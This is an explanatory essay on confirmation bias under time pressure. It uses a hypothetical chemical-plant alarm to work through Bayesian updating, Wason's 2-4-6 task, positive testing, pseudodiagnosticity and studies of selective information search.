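# Confirmation bias under time pressure: how a first interpretation shapes the evidence people look for

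## What does it mean to commit to an interpretation and then confirm it?

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, weigh or remember evidence in ways that favour a belief one already holds, usually without intending to. Francis Bacon complained in 1620 that the human understanding, once it has adopted an opinion, "draws all things else to support and agree with it". Psychologists have studied the tendency experimentally since the middle of the twentieth century, and they find it even in people who have no stake in the answer. It is a particular worry in jobs where people must act before they know what is going on. Pilots, physicians, air traffic controllers and plant operators often have to settle on a provisional interpretation, which then affects what they look at next and what they make of it.

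### An alarm with two explanations

In a hypothetical case, an operator in the control room of a chemical plant hears an alarm from a leak detector on a pipe. Either the sensor is faulty (A) or the pipe is leaking (B). Shutting down the line would lose a day's production, but a real leak would become dangerous within minutes, so the operator has to decide soon. At this plant, faulty sensors have caused three out of four such alarms.

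The alarm fits both explanations. From it the operator forms a mental model, a working picture of what is happening and what will happen next: the sensor is malfunctioning again, and the alarm will soon clear. At this stage that is only a guess, though a sensible one. The operator commits to it when they start to act or reason as if it were true. The commitment may be as small as calling the maintenance desk to ask when someone can replace the sensor, before establishing whether the sensor is at fault. The operator then naturally checks things related to the sensor, such as its fault history, and interprets the results in light of the assumed sensor fault, for example by attributing a dip in pressure to a brief problem with the pump. Finally, the operator silences the alarm or closes the valves.

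In real incidents, people move back and forth between assessing and planning. *Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994), a study of how people and systems fail in complex work, describes practitioners who make provisional assessments from partial data, update them as evidence arrives, and plan while they are still assessing. A provisional assessment does little harm as long as later evidence can still overturn it.

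Committing to an interpretation seems to make it harder to overturn. In *Confirmation Bias*, a review of the research, Nickerson (1998) concluded that once people take a position, their main purpose becomes defending it, even if they handled the evidence fairly beforehand. Many of the experiments behind this strong claim involve number puzzles, judgements of personality and arguments about public issues. We would need separate evidence to know whether it applies to a judgement that an operator made three minutes ago and has told no one about.

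Nickerson also distinguished deliberate from unwitting selectivity, which matters for how one judges the operator. A defence lawyer builds a one-sided case on purpose, and everybody in the courtroom knows it. Confirmation bias, as psychologists mostly use the term, refers to "unwitting selectivity in the acquisition and use of evidence". The operator who checks only the sensor's history is not deliberately building a case for A, and would probably say, sincerely, that they were investigating. Nickerson admitted that the distinction is hard to draw in practice. Still, it affects what might help, since telling people to be honest will do little for those who already think they are.

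### How much a piece of evidence is worth

To say that someone has treated evidence with bias, one needs some idea of what treating it without bias would look like. The usual standard is Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability that gives the amount by which a new piece of evidence should change a belief. It is easiest to use in terms of odds:

odds of A against B after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

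The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if A is true, divided by its probability if B is true. A ratio above 1 shifts the odds towards A and a ratio below 1 shifts them towards B. Evidence is diagnostic to the extent that the ratio differs from 1. (The calculation assumes that A and B are the only possibilities. A leaking pipe with a broken sensor would need a third hypothesis.)

The operator starts with odds of 3 to 1 for A, which is a probability of 75%. Suppose the operator glances at the panel and sees that the alarm light is on. The same detector drives both the light and the horn, so the light is equally likely to be on whether the sensor is faulty or the pipe is leaking. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the odds stay at 3 to 1.

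The pressure gauge is a separate instrument, and pressure usually falls when a pipe leaks. Say the probability of falling pressure is 0.1 under A, since demand further down the line sometimes lowers the pressure, and 0.8 under B. The likelihood ratio is 0.1 divided by 0.8, or 1 to 8. If the pressure is falling, the odds become 3 × 1/8, or 3 to 8. The probability of A drops from 75% to 3/11, or about 27%, which makes B the more likely explanation.

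If the pressure is steady, the odds for A rise to 13.5 to 1, or about 93%, because a steady reading is 4.5 times as likely under A (0.9) as under B (0.2). Before looking, the operator should expect steady pressure with probability 72.5% and falling pressure with probability 27.5%, so an operator who believes A has a good chance of finding support for it. But that support is worth having only because the check could have gone the other way. The average of the two possible resulting beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, is 75%, the same as the operator's confidence before the check. No honest check can be expected in advance to raise confidence. If every check an operator plans seems certain to favour A, the operator has either chosen uninformative checks or decided beforehand how to read them.

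People often ask how well the evidence fits their own hypothesis and forget to ask how well it fits the rival. A faulty sensor would produce the lit alarm, so the alarm feels like support for A, although a leak would produce it too. Nickerson described experiments in which people drew coloured beads from a bag and judged what mix of colours it held. Drawing a bead could raise their confidence in a working hypothesis even when that colour was equally probable under the alternative. Some psychologists have argued that this neglect of the rival accounts for much of what others call confirmation bias. If they are right, much of the bias can arise without any wish to be right or attachment to A.

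### Search, weighting and memory

Bias can enter at three places, and the alarm example shows how each would change the result. Each case assumes that the pressure really is falling, so an operator who used all the evidence properly would give A a probability of 27%.

It can enter in the search. The operator studies the alarm light and the sensor's history, and never looks at the pressure gauge. The probability of A stays at 75%. Selective search of this kind is hard to catch from the inside, because the operator has drawn no faulty inference from anything they saw. (It overlaps with a liking for positive tests, which are checks on cases where one's hypothesis predicts that something will be found, but such a test can be perfectly diagnostic.)

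Bias can enter when the operator weighs the evidence. Suppose the operator looks at the gauge but reasons that the pump has been erratic all week, and so treats falling pressure as half as likely under A as under B, when it is really one-eighth as likely. This leaves the odds at 3 to 2 in favor of A, a probability of 60%. Nickerson stressed that people seldom ignore contrary evidence outright; they are more inclined to discredit it or explain it away. Some explaining away is justified, since pumps can be erratic. The weighting is selective if the operator would not have brought up the pump had the pressure been steady.

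Memory is the third place where the bias can enter. The operator may remember past false alarms better than real ones and start from odds of 9 to 1 when the records support only 3 to 1. Even if the operator then reads the gauge properly, the odds are 9 to 8, which leaves A slightly more likely at 53%. The operator may also misremember the reading two minutes later, recalling that the pressure was "more or less steady". Nickerson reported work by the psychologist Deanna Kuhn in which people remembered evidence as fitting their theories better than it had. Some misremembered the evidence, and others misremembered the theory. An emergency that lasts minutes leaves little time for a fresh memory to change, so this kind of error probably matters less during the event than errors in search and weighting do. It matters a great deal afterwards, when investigators ask the operator what the gauge showed.

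Any one of the three is enough to leave A ahead when the full evidence puts it well behind. Bayes' rule gives the operator a degree of belief, but what to do also depends on how bad each mistake would be. At 75% for A, there is still a one-in-four chance of a leak, which may be reason enough to shut down the line.

### Terms that overlap

Research on accidents and medical error uses several related terms. Anchoring is latching on to an early feature of a case and then adjusting too little as more information comes in. Expectation bias, a term accident investigators often use, is perceiving what one expects to perceive. Premature closure is ending the search for a diagnosis before considering the evidence that would settle it. A fixation error is failing to revise one's assessment of a changing situation despite available evidence against it. Automation bias is relying on a machine's output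 instead of looking for information oneself, and so missing the machine's errors or omissions.

Confirmation bias differs from anchoring, premature closure, fixation and expectation bias, though it can accompany any of them. Anchoring concerns where a judgement starts and how far it then moves, so an anchored operator might look at every instrument and still adjust too little. Premature closure means searching too little, whereas an operator with confirmation bias may search for a long time but mostly for supporting evidence. Fixation describes a pattern over time without specifying its cause. *Behind Human Error* lists badly scheduled attention and difficulty in thinking of an alternative among the possible causes. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), in its 2026 report on a mid-air collision near Washington, used "expectation bias" for a tendency to attend to confirming visual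 information and overlook signs that the situation has changed. The NTSB added that this bias also distorts memories of past events towards the usual pattern. The visual tendency is very nearly confirmation bias, but the expectation may come from routine rather than from a hypothesis the person is testing.

Medical papers define "confirmation bias" in different ways. *Rethinking clinical decision-making to improve clinical reasoning* (2022) defines it as ignoring the evidence against an initial diagnosis, which is an error in weighing evidence. *Immersive high fidelity simulation of critically ill patients to study cognitive errors* (2017) defines it as spending time gathering selected information that reinforces a first impression, which is an error in searching for evidence. Two studies that count instances of confirmation bias could therefore be measuring different behaviour.

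Researchers also disagree about whether premature closure is a bias. The review *Cognitive biases in clinical decision-making in prehospital critical care* (2025) lists it as one and defines it as accepting a diagnosis without sufficient information. In *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) instead blame the misleading information that prompts an early, mistaken hypothesis, and see premature closure as a consequence of doctors' confidence in that hypothesis. They measured closure by how quickly students read the rest of a case after an early misleading clue, but concede that students might also read fast because they are skimming for support for their first idea. Although the terms are clearly defined, it is much harder to tell from someone's behaviour which one applies.

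### Deadlines, workload and stress

To ask whether hurry makes the bias worse, we also need to distinguish time pressure, workload and stress. Time pressure here means that the operator has a deadline, such as five minutes. The aviation briefing note *Workload (OGHFA BN)* expresses workload as the ratio of the resources a task requires to the resources available, so the same task can be a heavy load for a novice and a light one for a veteran. Stress is a state of the person. In *How much time to figure out how to get where?*, Plonski, Patel and colleagues (2025) define psychological stress as what follows when people judge that they may be unable to cope with the demands of a situation.

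Deadlines, heavy workloads and fear can each occur without the others. An operator with one alarm, five minutes and nothing else to do has a deadline but a modest workload. Another who spends a whole shift working through dozens of minor faults, none of them urgent, has a heavy workload but no pressing deadline. Either might be calm or frightened. Deadlines and workload could also do harm in different ways. A deadline limits how many checks the operator can make, while a heavy workload takes attention away from the checks. In the Washington collision, the NTSB found that one controller was covering both the helicopter and aeroplane positions, and that the extra workload had reduced his awareness of the traffic. More time would not by itself have reduced the number of aircraft he had to watch.

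Experimenters often treat time pressure as a form of stress and assume that a shorter deadline will produce it. Plonski and colleagues tested this assumption by giving 226 American adults either 25 or 35 minutes in total to plan routes on unfamiliar maps, and randomly marking some maps "urgent, hurry up!!!". The shorter deadline did not reliably raise either the stress people reported or the time pressure they felt. The urgent messages raised reported stress by 8.7 points on a 100-point scale and made people start drawing sooner, even though they did not reduce the time available. The null result for deadlines is only weak evidence against the assumption, because participants were planning as many routes as they could, so less time meant fewer routes and did not force a hasty decision on any one map.

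Other deadlines do cause stress. In *How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making* (2020), a study of people searching for answers to clinical questions, reported stress was 42% lower under low time pressure than under high, and confidence in the answers was 46% higher. In *Time-pressure perception and decision making*, Ordóñez, Benson and Pittarello distinguish deadlines from the pressure people perceive, and compare models of how deadlines produce that pressure. Readers of an experiment therefore need to know both the deadline and how much pressure participants felt.

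Stress and time pressure can also combine to impair decisions. Doroc, Yadav and Murawski (2025), in *Acute stress impairs decision-making at varying levels of decision complexity*, put 42 university students through a mock job interview and a hard arithmetic test before unsmiling observers, with a calm session on another day for comparison. In each session, the students judged whether some selection of items could reach a target value without exceeding a weight limit. In a later account, Doroc (2026), *Stressed and rushed?*, stress alone had little or no effect on the quality of these decisions. When the students were also short of time, stress lowered average quality by five percentage points. Where the target could be reached, accuracy fell from 83% to 57%, not far above guessing. The study's preprint reports that stress also made students run into time pressure more often, so the two were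 not independent. Doroc notes that the team had not planned to test the combination, and with 42 participants the result needs repeating. The students also had no first interpretation to defend, so the experiment did not test whether stress and haste make people cling to a decision they have already reached.

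## Why do people test an idea by looking for what it predicts?

The students in Doroc's stress experiment had no first idea, but the puzzle in Wason (1960), *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, gives people one almost at once. Wason told 29 psychology undergraduates that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule he had in mind. To discover the rule, they wrote down other sets of three numbers, with a reason for each, and after every set he told them whether it fitted. He asked them to announce the rule only when they felt highly confident of it. If they were wrong, he told them so and they carried on, for up to 45 minutes.

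The rule was "three numbers in increasing order". Six of the 29 named it without first announcing a wrong rule. Thirteen announced one wrong rule, nine announced two or more, and one student never announced anything. The record of a 19-year-old in her first year shows how easy it was to go wrong:

| Her numbers | Her reason | Do they rise by two? | Wason's answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8, 10, 12 | Two added each time | Yes | Fits |
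| 14, 16, 18 | Even numbers in order of magnitude | Yes | Fits |
| 20, 22, 24 | Same reason | Yes | Fits |
| 1, 3, 5 | Two added to the preceding number | Yes | Fits |

She then announced that the rule was to start with any number and add two each time. But any numbers that rise by two also rise, so Wason would have answered yes however many such sets she tried. A set like 2, 4, 7 would have exposed the mistake, because it breaks her rule and still fits his. She announced three more wrong rules, all about equal spacing, before she tried 1, 4, 9 and got the answer after 17 minutes.

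The six students who got the rule right the first time tried eight sets on average before announcing it, while those who began with a wrong rule had tried fewer than four. Wason concluded that very few intelligent young adults test their beliefs spontaneously when a problem does not look scientific. Yet ten of the 13 students who announced a single wrong rule got it right on their next attempt, so most of them needed only to be told they were wrong, though Wason pointed out that no authority does this in real life.

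Wetherick, an early critic, doubted that the sets showed what the students were trying to do. As Nickerson explains, someone might choose 3, 5, 7 either to support "rising by two" or to rule out "even numbers". The first-year student may have switched to 1, 3, 5 to rule out "even numbers". If so, she was trying to eliminate a hypothesis, but not the one she needed to eliminate.

### When a positive test can refute

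Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, offered a more general defence. They argued that Wason's students relied on positive tests, meaning that they tried numbers that fit their own proposed rule. Such a test is not in itself biased, since the answer can be no, but Wason had deliberately designed his task so that the answer would always be yes.

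Whether a positive test can refute a hypothesis depends on how the cases that fit the hypothesis relate to the cases that fit the truth. The two sets of cases can relate in five ways. The examples all use the hypothesis "rising by two".

| Relation | Example of a true rule | Can a positive test refute the hypothesis? | Can a test outside the hypothesis refute it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hypothesis lies inside the truth | Rising numbers | No | Yes: 2, 4, 7 fits |
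| The two overlap | Three even numbers | Yes: 1, 3, 5 does not fit | Yes: 4, 6, 2 fits |
| Hypothesis surrounds the truth | Consecutive even numbers | Yes: 1, 3, 5 does not fit | No |
| The two share no cases | None, since 2, 4, 6 belongs to both | Yes, every time | Yes, sometimes |
| The two coincide | Rising by two | No | No |

People testing an idea usually can't know which row describes their situation. If the true rule had been "consecutive even numbers", a student who tried only sets that broke "rising by two" would never have discovered the error. Klayman and Ha therefore distinguished testing cases that the hypothesis predicts will fail from testing the cases most likely to prove it wrong, which are often cases it predicts will succeed. The advice to "seek disconfirmation" doesn't make this distinction.

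Suppose a plant has 1,000 valves, of which 100 are defective. An engineer suspects that the defective valves are the 100 from a certain supplier, but only 50 of those are defective. If the engineer inspects one of the supplier's valves, a positive test, there is a 50% chance that it is sound, which would expose an error in the hypothesis. If the engineer inspects a valve from elsewhere, the chance of exposing an error by finding a defect is 50 in 900, or just under 6%. The hypothesis is wrong about 50 valves in each group, but a positive test is more likely to find one because the supplier's group is much smaller.

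If the suspected and defective groups are the same size but not identical, the positive test in this plant is nine times as likely as the negative test to expose an error, however much the groups overlap. This advantage depends on the thing one is looking for being fairly rare and the hypothesis picking out roughly the right number of cases. Klayman and Ha thought that both conditions hold for many real questions, such as who will develop schizophrenia. Wason's task met the first condition, since only about one in six sets drawn from a large range of numbers is in increasing order. But the hypothesis "rising by two" picked out far too few cases, covering only a tiny fraction of the increasing sets.

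Inspecting the supplier's valves can show that the engineer has blamed sound ones, but it can't reveal defective valves from other suppliers. To find those, the engineer could look up where valves already known to be defective came from. Half would come from other suppliers, so this check also has a 50% chance of exposing an error. Klayman and Ha count it as a second form of positive testing. Under the same two conditions, it finds missed cases far more efficiently than inspecting random valves from other suppliers.

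In 1980, Tweney and colleagues ran a version of Wason's task whose results are hard to explain if positive testing itself is the problem. They kept the same rule but called every rising set "DAX" and every other set "MED", instead of saying that a set did or did not fit, as Wason had. Participants made even fewer tests outside their hypothesis than usual, yet did much better, because they treated DAX and MED as two rules to discover and ran positive tests on both.

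### When the rival predicts the same result

A positive test, which looks for a result that an idea predicts, provides little evidence for the idea when the result is about as likely under a rival hypothesis (a likelihood ratio close to 1).

In experiments that Snyder and Swann published in 1978, for example, people chose interview questions from a list to test either whether someone was an extravert or whether someone was an introvert. Those testing for extraversion favoured questions such as "What would you do if you wanted to liven things up at a party?" Klayman and Ha cite later work in which introverts and extraverts both accepted the premise of such questions and gave similar answers. In their view, the interviewers' mistake was to take an uninformative question for an informative one. "Do you like parties?" would have been a more informative positive test.

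People may ask less leading questions when they write their own. Swann and Giuliano (1987), in *Confirmatory Search Strategies in Social Interaction*, asked 49 students to do this, and none of their questions were as leading as those on Snyder and Swann's list. Students did ask more about a trait when testing for it than when testing for its opposite, but they didn't always look mainly for support. Those testing for introversion wrote an average of 2.25 questions where a yes would indicate extraversion, and only 0.83 where a yes would indicate introversion. Perhaps they thought extraversion was easier to detect, or more polite to ask about.

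Swann and Giuliano's second experiment tested the effect of commitment more directly. They gave 68 students a personality profile of a stranger and told some that the test it came from was extremely accurate, and others that it was "wrong almost as often as it is right". Each student then picked the eight questions they thought would reveal most about the stranger. Those who trusted the profile chose an average of 4.7 questions that probed for the trait it described and 3.3 for the opposite trait. They also favoured leading questions when probing for the expected trait. Those who distrusted the profile split their questions almost evenly. So the students' questions were one-sided when they felt sure, which is when a good opposing question would have been most useful.

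In a third experiment, merely entertaining a belief made evidence likely to support it seem more diagnostic. This suggests how someone who sincerely wants to find out whether a belief is true can still choose the question most likely to support it, because that question seems the most informative.

### Can people recognise a good question?

People can choose questions that help them tell two hypotheses apart if someone shows them what each hypothesis predicts. In 1986, Skov and Sherman invented a planet with two equally common kinds of creature, Gloms and Fizos, and asked people which questions they would put to an unseen creature to find out which kind it was. Participants saw a list of the percentage of each kind with each feature. For instance, 90% of Gloms and 50% of Fizos gurgle a lot, while 72% of Gloms and 68% of Fizos play the harmonica. Participants strongly preferred to ask about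 features like gurgling, where the two percentages are far apart, even though asking a suspected Glom about the harmonica would also be a decent way to get a yes.

McKenzie notes in *Hypothesis Testing and Evaluation* that when two questions would test their hypothesis equally well, people also tend to pick the one whose answer will be yes if the hypothesis is true. McKenzie argues that this need not cause bias if people allow for it when they interpret the answer. On this view, Wason's students went wrong by becoming confident after tests that could not have revealed a broader rule.

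Interpreting the answer is hard, though. If a creature says it gurgles, the probability that it is a Glom rises from 50% to 64%. If it says it doesn't, the probability falls to 17%. The unexpected "no" is much stronger evidence than the expected "yes", so anyone who gives them equal weight will read too much into the yes or too little into the no. Slowiaczek, Klayman and colleagues (1992), in *Information selection and use in hypothesis testing*, found that people could take into account how diagnostic a question was when choosing it, but were worse at drawing inferences from the answers.

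How people test an idea also depends heavily on whether they have a specific alternative in mind. Doherty, Chadwick and colleagues (1996), in *On people's understanding of the diagnostic implications of probabilistic data*, describe an experiment by Trope and Mackie in which people made up their own questions. The questions were diagnostic only when there was a named alternative.

### Collecting facts about one hypothesis

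Outside the laboratory, people aren't given a list with both percentages. In a 1982 study, Doherty and a colleague, Kern, had already tested what happens when people must ask for the second figure themselves. They gave 65 advanced medical students a problem about an imaginary island with two equally common diseases. A patient had a fever and a rash, and the students learned that 84% of people with disease A get a rash. They could uncover one more figure: how common the rash is in disease B, how common fever is in A, or how common fever is in B.

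If 95% of people with disease B get a rash, the rash slightly favours B, even though the 84% figure sounds like good evidence for A. To compare the two diseases, the students needed the figure for B. Of the 65 students, 11 chose the figure needed for the comparison on both problems, and about seven would have done so by choosing at random. Psychologists use the term pseudodiagnosticity for the habit of gathering data about one hypothesis and treating it as if it could decide between two.

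The students may have assumed that the two percentages must add up to 100, in which case 84% for A would imply 16% for B and they would not need to look it up. Doherty and colleagues therefore told 155 students, in bold type, that the figures could add up to anything. Even so, only 45 asked for the figure that completed the comparison. Another 69 asked for a second fact about the hypothesis they already had a figure for, and the remaining 41 asked for that second fact under the rival hypothesis.

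Doherty and colleagues concluded that people choose well when they are told what both hypotheses predict, but poorly when they have to seek out what one of the hypotheses predicts. Results from both kinds of task fit this conclusion, including those from an experiment in which two of the same researchers used the Gloms and Fizos for both kinds.

The second kind of choice is less clearly an error. Crupi, Tentori and Lombardi (2009) argue in *Pseudodiagnosticity Revisited* that the other figures can be informative too. The island patient has a fever as well as a rash, so if only 10% of people with disease A run a fever, that counts against A. They calculated how much each hidden figure should improve a person's chance of picking the right hypothesis. The calculation assumes that the hypotheses start out equally likely, that the two symptoms are independent within each disease, and that a hidden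 figure is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%.

Suppose the known figure for a symptom under A is 65%. The unknown figure for the same symptom under B would be 50% on average, so A is already more likely, at 0.65 ÷ (0.65 + 0.5), or 57%. Asking for a second fact about A raises the expected chance of a correct choice by 8.4 percentage points, while asking for the symptom's figure under B raises it by only 5.3. If the known figure is 35%, asking about B raises the chance by 7.2 points and asking more about A raises it by 3.4. People's choices seem to follow the same pattern. In experiments by Mynatt and colleagues in 1993, 59% asked for more about A when the first figure was 65%, but 57% asked about B when it was 35%.

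This is a good reason not to cite the task as proof that people cannot reason about evidence, but it is weaker as a defence of how they reason. Crupi and colleagues themselves say that a simple habit of asking about whichever hypothesis looks likelier would produce much the same choices. Their calculation also assumes that people know nothing about the hidden figures. Someone with experience of both diseases would have a fair idea of what each one does, and would lose a good deal by ignoring it.

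### The alarm light and the pressure gauge

For the operator in the chemical plant, looking at the alarm light is a positive test of the sensor explanation, but a useless one, because the light would be on whether or not that explanation was correct.

Checking the pressure is also a positive test, because the sensor explanation predicts a steady reading, but here a leak would probably give a different result. The operator has to ask what each instrument would show if the pipe were leaking, but doesn't have to try to prove themselves wrong or even doubt the sensor explanation very much. The experiments suggest that people often skip this question unless someone has shown them what the rival explanation predicts.

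Being thorough could also mislead the operator. Suppose the alarm is cutting in and out, which the manual lists as a common symptom of a faulty sensor. The operator might then look up the other symptoms of a faulty sensor and find that several match. If a small leak also makes the alarm cut in and out, the first match is only weak evidence of a faulty sensor, and the operator will not learn this by reading more about sensors.

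*Relevance-driven information search in "pseudodiagnostic" reasoning*, a 2012 paper, cites research suggesting that people search more diagnostically when choosing between two courses of action than when working out which of two hypotheses is true. The operator has to choose an action and also work out which hypothesis is true.

Time pressure may also lead people to test this way. Klayman and Ha saw positive testing as a default that people use when they lack specific knowledge or have too much to think about, and they cite experiments in which people tested more widely when they had enough tests and no pressure for a quick verdict. But haste cannot be the only cause, because 22 of Wason's 29 students began with a wrong rule even though he had told them there was no time limit. He had, however, asked them to use as few sets of numbers as possible, which may have discouraged the extra test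 they needed.

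## How does a first judgement change what people look for and how they weigh it?

Wason's students had to invent their own tests without knowing what the answers would be. In experiments on selective search, people state a judgement and then choose what to read from items whose titles show which side each one takes. Picking the supporting items is different from running a positive test, because people already know that those items will agree with their judgement.

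After making a decision, people tend to choose reading that supports it. In 2009, Hart and colleagues combined 91 studies of this behaviour. On average, people chose 1.92 supporting items for every contrary one, according to Chaxel, Russo and Kerimi (2013) in *Preference-driven biases in decision makers' information search and evaluation*. The imbalance was larger among people strongly committed to their view and among people who scored as closed-minded.

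### Choosing one item at a time

In most of these studies, people saw a list of everything available before they chose, but at work, information tends to turn up piece by piece. To find out whether this matters, Jonas, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2001), in *Confirmation Bias in Sequential Information Search After Preliminary Decisions*, asked 36 students in Munich whether German health insurance should pay for alternative medicine. The students made a preliminary decision, knowing they would make a final one later. They could then read any of 16 one-page expert statements, half on each side. A two-sentence summary of each statement showed which side it took.

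Half of the students marked the statements they wanted on a full list and read them afterwards. They chose an average of 3.17 supporting statements and 2.39 contrary ones, a difference of 0.78. The others saw the summaries in pairs, one from each side, and read their choices before seeing the next pair. They chose 5.28 supporting statements and 2.94 contrary ones, a difference of 2.33. The second group read at least as much contrary evidence as the first, so they were not avoiding it, but they read much more supporting evidence.

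A second experiment, with 60 students, separately tested the effects of seeing the summaries one by one and of reading the statements along the way. Only seeing the summaries one by one had a reliable effect. To test whether this was because students without a list lost track of how one-sided their choices were becoming, the researchers had 17 students choose from eight summaries one at a time. They then gave the students a sheet with their choices marked on it and let them choose from a list of eight more. The students' choices stayed about as one-sided, with a difference of 0.94 in the first round and 1.12 in the second.

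Jonas and colleagues suspected that people who see items one at a time compare each one with their decision, which reminds them of the decision and deepens their commitment to it, while people who see a list compare the items with each other. In a fourth experiment, they therefore asked half of 60 students to rate each summary before deciding whether to read the statement. These students rated how credible and persuasive the statement was likely to be and how competent its author seemed.

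| How students saw the summaries | Rated each one first? | Supporting statements chosen | Contrary statements chosen | Difference (before rounding) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full list | No | 2.33 | 1.27 | 1.07 |
| Full list | Yes | 3.13 | 1.73 | 1.40 |
| One at a time | No | 5.13 | 2.07 | 3.07 |
| One at a time | Yes | 2.60 | 1.53 | 1.07 |

Rating the summaries removed the extra bias, but only because students asked for less supporting material. They did not ask for more opposing material. Among students who rated nothing, those who saw the summaries one at a time reported more commitment to their decision than those who saw them in a list (8.40 against 6.33 on a ten-point scale), but no more confidence that it was right. Commitment statistically accounted for part of the effect. But students reported it after making their selections, so one-sided choosing may have produced the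 commitment rather than the reverse.

The samples were also lopsided: 157 of the 173 students across the four experiments favoured paying for alternative medicine, and the 16 who opposed it showed no clear preference for their own side. The results therefore mostly describe people defending one popular opinion on a subject many of them already cared about.

The operator in the chemical plant also gets information one piece at a time. The students could read as many statements as they liked, so reading extra supporting ones only took them some more time. An operator with five minutes can make only a few checks, and each one that only adds support for the sensor explanation may replace a check of the pressure gauge.

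### A leaning and a decision

Chaxel and colleagues tested whether people look for supporting evidence before they have made a decision. In one study, 88 students considered buying a digital camera and staying at a hotel. In another, 36 students considered four products ranging from a light bulb to a laptop. The students moved an unnumbered slider to show which way they were leaning. They then chose at least five of 15 customer reviews to read, knowing only how many stars each reviewer had given. In both studies, students who leaned towards buying did not pick more favourable reviews than those who leaned against it.

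In a third study, 60 people recruited online considered whether to buy a laptop. They read five posts before deciding and three afterwards, choosing each time among websites described as likely to be favourable or likely to be critical. Before the decision, people leaning towards buying chose favourable sites 38% of the time, and people leaning against chose them 36% of the time. Afterwards, those who had decided to buy chose favourable sites 57% of the time, and those who had decided not to chose them 30% of the time. The odds ratio, which would be 1 if both groups chose favourable sites equally often, rose from 1.08 before the decision to 3.09 after it.

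The students in Munich had not made their final decision either, but they searched one-sidedly. Unlike the shoppers, they had been told to state a preliminary decision. Chaxel and colleagues also describe several experiments in which people were asked for a tentative choice, and most found a bias towards supporting information. In one that found no bias, Carlson and Guha had asked people which of two backpacks was ahead, as if the choice were an unfinished horse race. The wording may not explain the result, though, because Carlson and Guha offered only two sources. In other research, people who could choose only between one supporting and one contrary item tended to pick the contrary one.

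If the bias does depend on stating a decision, an operator who silently suspects the sensor may still search fairly, and the bias may begin when they call the maintenance desk. But the shoppers had less reason than the operator to search fairly after deciding, because their imagined purchase was already made and a critical review could no longer improve it. The operator needs to find out about a leak just as much after the call as before.

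### When a friendly source is the better one

People may also choose a source that leans their way because they misjudge how informative it is. In *How Do People Choose Between Biased Information Sources?*, Charness, Oprea and Yuksel (2018) gave participants no reason to prefer either answer. They told participants the odds that a hidden colour was green or orange, and paid them for guessing it correctly. Before guessing, participants chose a report from one of two computerised sources with known and opposite biases. The odds changed each round, so nobody had a long-held belief to protect. Even so, people who consistently chose the source biased towards the likelier colour were as common as those who chose the better source.

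The source more likely to agree with a first judgement is sometimes the better one to ask. Suppose the operator, who is 75% sure that the sensor is faulty, can ask one of two technicians. The first always recognises a faulty sensor but mistakes 30% of leaks for faulty sensors. The second always recognises a leak but mistakes 30% of faulty sensors for leaks. The operator has a 92.5% chance of being right by trusting the first technician and a 77.5% chance by trusting the second, because the first makes mistakes only when there is a leak, which is less likely than a faulty sensor.

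Suppose neither technician gives a wrong answer, but both sometimes say they can't tell. The first identifies 90% of faulty sensors and 60% of leaks, and the second identifies 60% of faulty sensors and 90% of leaks. An operator who makes the best guess whenever the technician can't tell will be right 92.5% of the time with the first and 97.5% with the second. Because the second technician identifies most leaks, "I can't tell" from them is good evidence of a faulty sensor.

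Many participants applied the same rule in both kinds of case, and tended to defend it in a survey afterwards. Using it in both hurt their accuracy. Compared with guessing the more likely colour, participants who chose the better source improved their accuracy about seven times as much as those who chose the worse one.

### Looking longer at the chosen option

After choosing an option, people can also favour it by looking at it for longer. *Humans actively sample evidence to support prior beliefs* (Kaanders and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which 28 people briefly saw two patches of dots and chose the one they thought had more. They rated their confidence, then had four seconds to look again before making a second choice. They could switch freely between the patches but see only one at a time. Participants spent longer on the patch they had chosen, especially when they had been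 confident, even though they needed a good look at both to compare them. The more their looking time favoured the chosen patch, the less likely they were to change their minds.

A second experiment found the same result in 18 people and added sessions in which the experimenters controlled how long people saw each patch. On two-thirds of the trials in those sessions, one patch appeared for three times as long as the other. This imbalance had no detectable effect on whether people changed their minds. Kaanders and colleagues concluded that lopsided evidence affects the next choice only if people have gathered it themselves.

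A simpler explanation of the result is that people who still lean towards their first choice may both look at it longer and stick with it, without the longer look causing them to stick with it. When experimenters set the viewing times, the times no longer reflect anyone's leaning, so the link would disappear in any case. Kaanders and colleagues reject a similar explanation, arguing that viewing times predicted confidence in the second choice in only one of the two experiments, but their results show that relation in both.

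In sessions where participants could look where they liked, they changed their minds about as often as in the other sessions, and their accuracy did not clearly differ. The chosen patch stayed highlighted on the screen, which may have drawn their eyes to it. The experiment is good evidence that people look longer at what they have chosen, but weaker evidence that this keeps them from correcting a mistake.

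### Evidence that arrives after a choice

The shoppers who searched evenly before deciding still rated reviews in line with the way they were leaning. In the laptop study, 50 other people rated the same posts without considering a purchase. Compared with those ratings, the shoppers' ratings shifted towards their own leaning by about 6 points on a 100-point scale before the decision and about 4 points after it. The difference between the two shifts could easily be chance. Chaxel and colleagues suggest that people can see when they are picking only the five-star reviews, and correct for it, but have no such warning when they read a review too kindly. Most of their participants described their own search as balanced and thought that looking for support was undesirable.

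To study weighting more closely, researchers have used simple judgements that people are unlikely to have feelings about. In *Confidence drives a neural confirmation bias*, Rollwage, Loosen and colleagues (2020) showed people moving dots for a third of a second and asked whether the dots were drifting left or right. Participants answered, stated their confidence, saw a second burst of dots and answered again. The second burst always moved in the same direction as the first, so it supported correct first answers and contradicted wrong ones.

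In the first of three studies, with 28 people, the researchers raised confidence without raising accuracy by making more of the dots move together in both directions. Confidence rose by only 2.4 percentage points on average, but the people whose confidence rose most also had the largest drop in how often they changed their minds.

Sticking with a confident answer can be reasonable, since people are often confident because the first evidence was strong. To separate this from bias, the researchers used a drift-diffusion model, which treats a decision as a running total of noisy evidence that moves until it reaches one of two boundaries, one for each answer. Strong early evidence should start the total for the second decision closer to the boundary for the first answer, but it should not change how fast new evidence moves the total. The researchers fitted the model to the choices and response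 times of 23 people. Confident people started closer to their first answer, and they also added up agreeing evidence faster than contrary evidence. This difference in speed, which is a form of selective weighting, was the larger effect.

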